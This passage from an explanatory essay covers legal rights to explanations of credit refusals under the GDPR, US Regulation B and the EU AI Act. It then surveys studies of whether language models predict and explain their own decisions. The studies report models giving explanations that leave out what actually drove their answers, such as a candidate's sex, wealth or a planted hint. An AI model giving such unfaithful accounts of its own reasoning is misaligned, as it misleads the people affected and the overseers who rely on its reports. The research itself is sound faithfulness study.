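The Vienna court asked whether it could inspect such data itself without showing them to CK. The Court of Justice held that a company wanting to protect other people's data or its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, and it should choose a form of disclosure that protects other people's rights where possible. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was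 at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Under this procedure, a judge could compare our applicant with the one who got the loan without telling our applicant who that person was.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives refused applicants a different kind of explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. According to the text quoted by BankersOnline, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

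In its *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the duty to mean that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal one. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example, the bank would therefore have to mention age. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so our applicant might read "income" without learning about the £37,500.

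The CFPB accepts several ways to select the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose people who only just passed have an average income of 39 and an average debt of 6, while the averages for all applicants are 32 and 2.

| | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|
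| Our applicant | 60 | −15 |
| Average of those who just passed | 78 | −18 |
| Applicant's difference from that average | −18 | +3 |
| Average of all applicants | 64 | −6 |
| Applicant's difference from that average | −4 | −9 |

The first comparison gives income as the only reason, and the second puts debt first. Both are acceptable, so a lender can choose between them. If the file wrongly includes a debt, only the second notice is likely to alert the applicant. When a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS notes. The applicant then knows where else to look for a mistake.

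These duties were still in place in August 2026, but the CFPB had withdrawn its main guidance on how they apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the reasons listed on its sample forms unless those reasons accurately described why a model had refused someone. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

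Withdrawing the circulars didn't change Regulation B. In the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, ticking the closest reason on a form is still not enough if the lender didn't use that factor. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued the CFPB in October 2026 for removing or narrowing three other protections in the regulation. Rouzer's employer, the National Consumer Law Center, is helping to represent them.

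### The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems. The article applies to most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That organisation, rather than the developer, answers applicants' requests, but the developer must give it the information it needs to do so.

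It isn't clear how useful Article 86 is in late 2026. The European Parliament and Council changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, apply only from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the later date covers systems that control access to essential services.

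Article 86 belongs to a different part of the Act, so it appears to have applied since August. But it depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet, and the developer's duty to supply information also starts in December 2027. A refused applicant may therefore find it hard to use the right it grants before then.

### Which of these rules reach the internal state

None of these rules clearly entitles the affected person to see a model's internal state. The American notice must name the factors behind the decision, but doesn't have to describe how the model combined them. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which an organisation could probably give without examining the model's parameters or activations.

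The GDPR comes closest, because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". Even so, the bank with the formula and the bank with two stored cases could give the applicant the same explanation, although they follow different procedures. Both could truthfully write that an income of £37,500 would have been enough, and the 2025 judgment allows a national court to accept that from either bank.

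The GDPR gives data protection authorities, unlike applicants, the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, which could include a model's parameters. A company that withholds its formula as a trade secret must show it to the authority or court that decides on the claim. If our applicant suspects that the bank has misdescribed how its program works, they will probably need an authority or court to examine it.

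## Whether language models can state their own counterfactuals

If a bank used a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to read each application as text and reply "approve" or "refuse", it could also prompt the model to state what would have changed the reply. This takes much less work than a search, but it removes a safeguard. A search algorithm can run the model on a changed application and confirm that the decision changes before anyone sees the explanation. A language model writes its counterfactual as it writes any other text, without testing the changed application.

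Suppose the bank's language model decides by the loan rule and refuses our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 5. It could explain the refusal badly in two ways. It might write that an income of £35,000 would have been enough, which is false because the score would be only 55. Or it might write that an income of £100,000 and no debt would have been enough. That is true, because the score would be 200, but the applicant would learn very little from it about where the decision changes.

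### Changes that overshoot or fall short

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found both problems in seven language models. They set three tasks:

- predict whether someone earns over $50,000 from their age and education
- predict whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- predict whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

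Each feature could take only certain values, which left 1,920, 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers asked each model about every input and so mapped its whole decision boundary. They didn't need the predictions to be correct, because they were testing only whether a model could predict its own answers.

After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would change. They then gave it the revised input in a separate conversation, where its earlier prediction couldn't influence it, and checked whether its answer changed.

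They also measured how far each valid revision overshot. To calculate distance, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, in thousands of pounds. Our applicant's nearest counterfactual raises income to 37.5 and leaves debt unchanged, at a distance of (7.5/100 + 0)/2 = 0.0375. A revision with an income of 100 and no debt is at a distance of (70/100 + 5/50)/2 = 0.4. The excess distance of that revision is the difference between the two, about 0.36. The largest possible distance between two applications is 1.

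The table gives the percentage of revisions that changed the model's answer, first when the researchers asked for any change that would work and then when they asked for the smallest one.

| Model | Income: any | Income: smallest | House: any | House: smallest | Heart: any | Heart: smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 50 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 15 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
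| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 | 11 | 92 | 13 | 94 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 | 10 | 78 | 21 | 91 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 18 | 100 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 52 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| o3 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 32 |
| Average | 97 | 36 | 96 | 20 | 98 | 27 |

When the models could make any change that altered their prediction, they usually changed more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 altered its prediction every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. To raise its predicted price for a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house possible in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Someone who knew nothing about o3 could guess that it would call that house expensive.

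When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most revisions were too small to change the model's decision. The few that worked were very close to the minimum, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, partly because a tiny change works only if the input was already near the boundary. On average, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases when any change would do and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

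### Why the models miss

A language model's answers can vary with the wording of a question, so there might have been no stable boundary to find. To test this, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings. Its predictions changed with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the revisions that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

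Llama also did about equally badly across 20 rewordings of each request. The trade-off persisted when its answers were sampled with more randomness and under three other measures of distance. The paper describes the distance check as using the house-price task, but its figures for the original distance measure match those for the income task.

Poor arithmetic may explain some of the failures of the four models without built-in reasoning. When they had to pick the nearest of four houses, they were right 58–72% of the time, and they had to give their counterfactuals without writing out any working. But the three reasoning models picked the nearest house at least 98% of the time and still failed at the main task.

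Mayne and colleagues think the missing step was self-prediction. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices. The model calculated distances correctly, but it treated the decision boundary as some other model's and never considered what it would itself answer about the revised house. Giving it six-step instructions to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its valid revisions overshot slightly more. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. They leave open whether different training would solve the problem.

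### Results from later tests

All seven models date from April 2025 or earlier. Later tests use different tasks, so they don't show how newer models would do on these tables, but newer models still make simple mistakes about their own behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question, including whether an edit would change the model's answer and what edit would change it. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623. Both predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would make no difference, but when the researchers inserted it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

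Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about the code it writes. It predicted that a request for three oddly named variables would not affect whether it used loops. It had used loops in two of five attempts without the request, and it used loops in all five attempts with it.

A model whose answers rarely change can appear good at predicting whether an edit will change its answer by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better models did than a guess based only on how often each outcome occurs. By this measure, models had some skill at self-prediction, but more capable models weren't consistently better. Some small and mid-sized models beat several of the strongest at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

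Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the older LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough that the model would classify them differently. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to identify their reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the words people consider important, but less likely to change the classification.

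These results are compatible with the failures on tables. Changing "terrible" to "great" reverses the label almost any classifier gives a review, so a model can succeed using general information about reviews. Finding the house size at which its own answer changes requires much more specific information about the model itself.

Models also seem to predict their own behaviour least accurately near a decision boundary, which is where minimal counterfactuals lie. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama models could predict whether they would refuse various requests. Accuracy dropped near the boundary between refusing and complying, where the models' behaviour varied.

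### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

People ask language models for reasons more often than for counterfactuals, but reasons imply counterfactuals. If the bank's model writes that it refused our applicant because of a low income, then a high enough income should change the decision, and changing a detail it didn't mention, such as the applicant's sex, should not.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited the candidates' age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned sex.

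To look for such patterns more generally, they had a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version, measured how much the answers shifted, and correlated this with how often the explanations implied that the concept mattered. A score of 1 would mean the two matched perfectly.

On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The samples are too small to rank the models reliably, and what the explanations omitted is more informative than the scores. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and the low-income man asked for help with measurements. The models had to say which man was generally incompetent. Both GPT models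 almost always declined to choose, and explained that the question was ambiguous. Without the information about wealth, they often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth therefore made them more cautious, but their explanations almost never cited it.

In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's answers depended most on the description of her mental state on arrival. Its explanations never mentioned that description, but always mentioned her vital signs, which affected the answers much less.

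### Whether explanations help readers predict other answers

Another test of an explanation is whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to related questions, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls counterfactual simulatability. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader.

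A reader might have predicted the second answer anyway, so the test needs a comparison without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the share of the possible improvement that an explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

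The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly records about health, income and business. Five language models acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains of 11% to 37%. Randomness in the answers limits the possible gain, but Qwen3-32B's gain of 36% was still well below its maximum of about 78%.

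These results are more encouraging than the 2025 ones, but the test is easier. A reader only has to predict the answer to a similar case, and an explanation can help with that even if it doesn't locate the boundary. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening, but when the sexes were swapped, it swerved the car into the men.

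Because people may use explanations differently from language models, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both as readers. Mayne and colleagues (2026) describe its results as positive.

### Training models to predict themselves

Several groups have tried to supply the missing training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models when their written reasoning let a reader predict their answers to changed questions. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Before training, readers of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on one dataset caught 12% of the cases in which the hint had changed its answer. After training, they caught 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. But on more general changes to questions, training raised readers' accuracy by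 only about 2 percentage points. Training also helped little with hints against an answer, which the researchers tested on Qwen3-235B.

A model can learn to detect what influenced its decision without learning to mention it in its explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their decision. The models improved greatly at this but still left influential phrases out of their explanations. They began to include these phrases only when the researchers rewarded them for mentioning a phrase if, and only if, it had changed the decision.

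*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used unplanned behaviour instead of hints. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short program did, but it made this mistake in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how such edits would affect their own answers. Both models improved, including on hints, which were not in their training. Training them to write free explanations worked less well. Those explanations misled strong readers with specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

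These methods mostly teach a model to judge a change someone else proposes, which is easier than finding the smallest change that works. Zeng and colleagues also had models propose edits as one of their tasks, and their training raised overall scores in three families of open models.

### Self-prediction and the internal state

The accuracy of a language model's counterfactual shows how well the model predicted its own behaviour, but even a true counterfactual doesn't describe how the model reached its decision. A model could truthfully write that an income of £37,500 would have been enough whether it used a formula, like the first bank, or two stored cases, like the second. It might also write, "I doubled your income and subtracted three times your debt." That is a claim about its internal state, and confirming it would require intervening on the model's internal values.

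A model may predict its own behaviour correctly without any special access to its internal state. One test for such access is whether the model predicts itself better than another model does from the same evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour beat a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. In the tests by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, readers gained 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more from a model's own explanations than from explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict themselves and each other.

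*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that even a real advantage could arise because training stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieves without monitoring how it makes any particular decision.

Information about a model's internal state also may not help anyone predict its decisions. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe another model's activations, then asked it which edits would change that model's behaviour. Claude did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

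The most direct evidence of a connection between a model's explanations and its own behaviour comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using examples of its behaviour from before the training. They also penalised changes in its behaviour, but it still drifted a little. On one set of multiple-choice questions, where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases.

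They then copied activations from one question into another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the decision and the explanation rely on many of the same activations in the model trained with the penalty. The explanation states only how the answer would change without the hint, so the researchers had to intervene on the activations to discover this connection.
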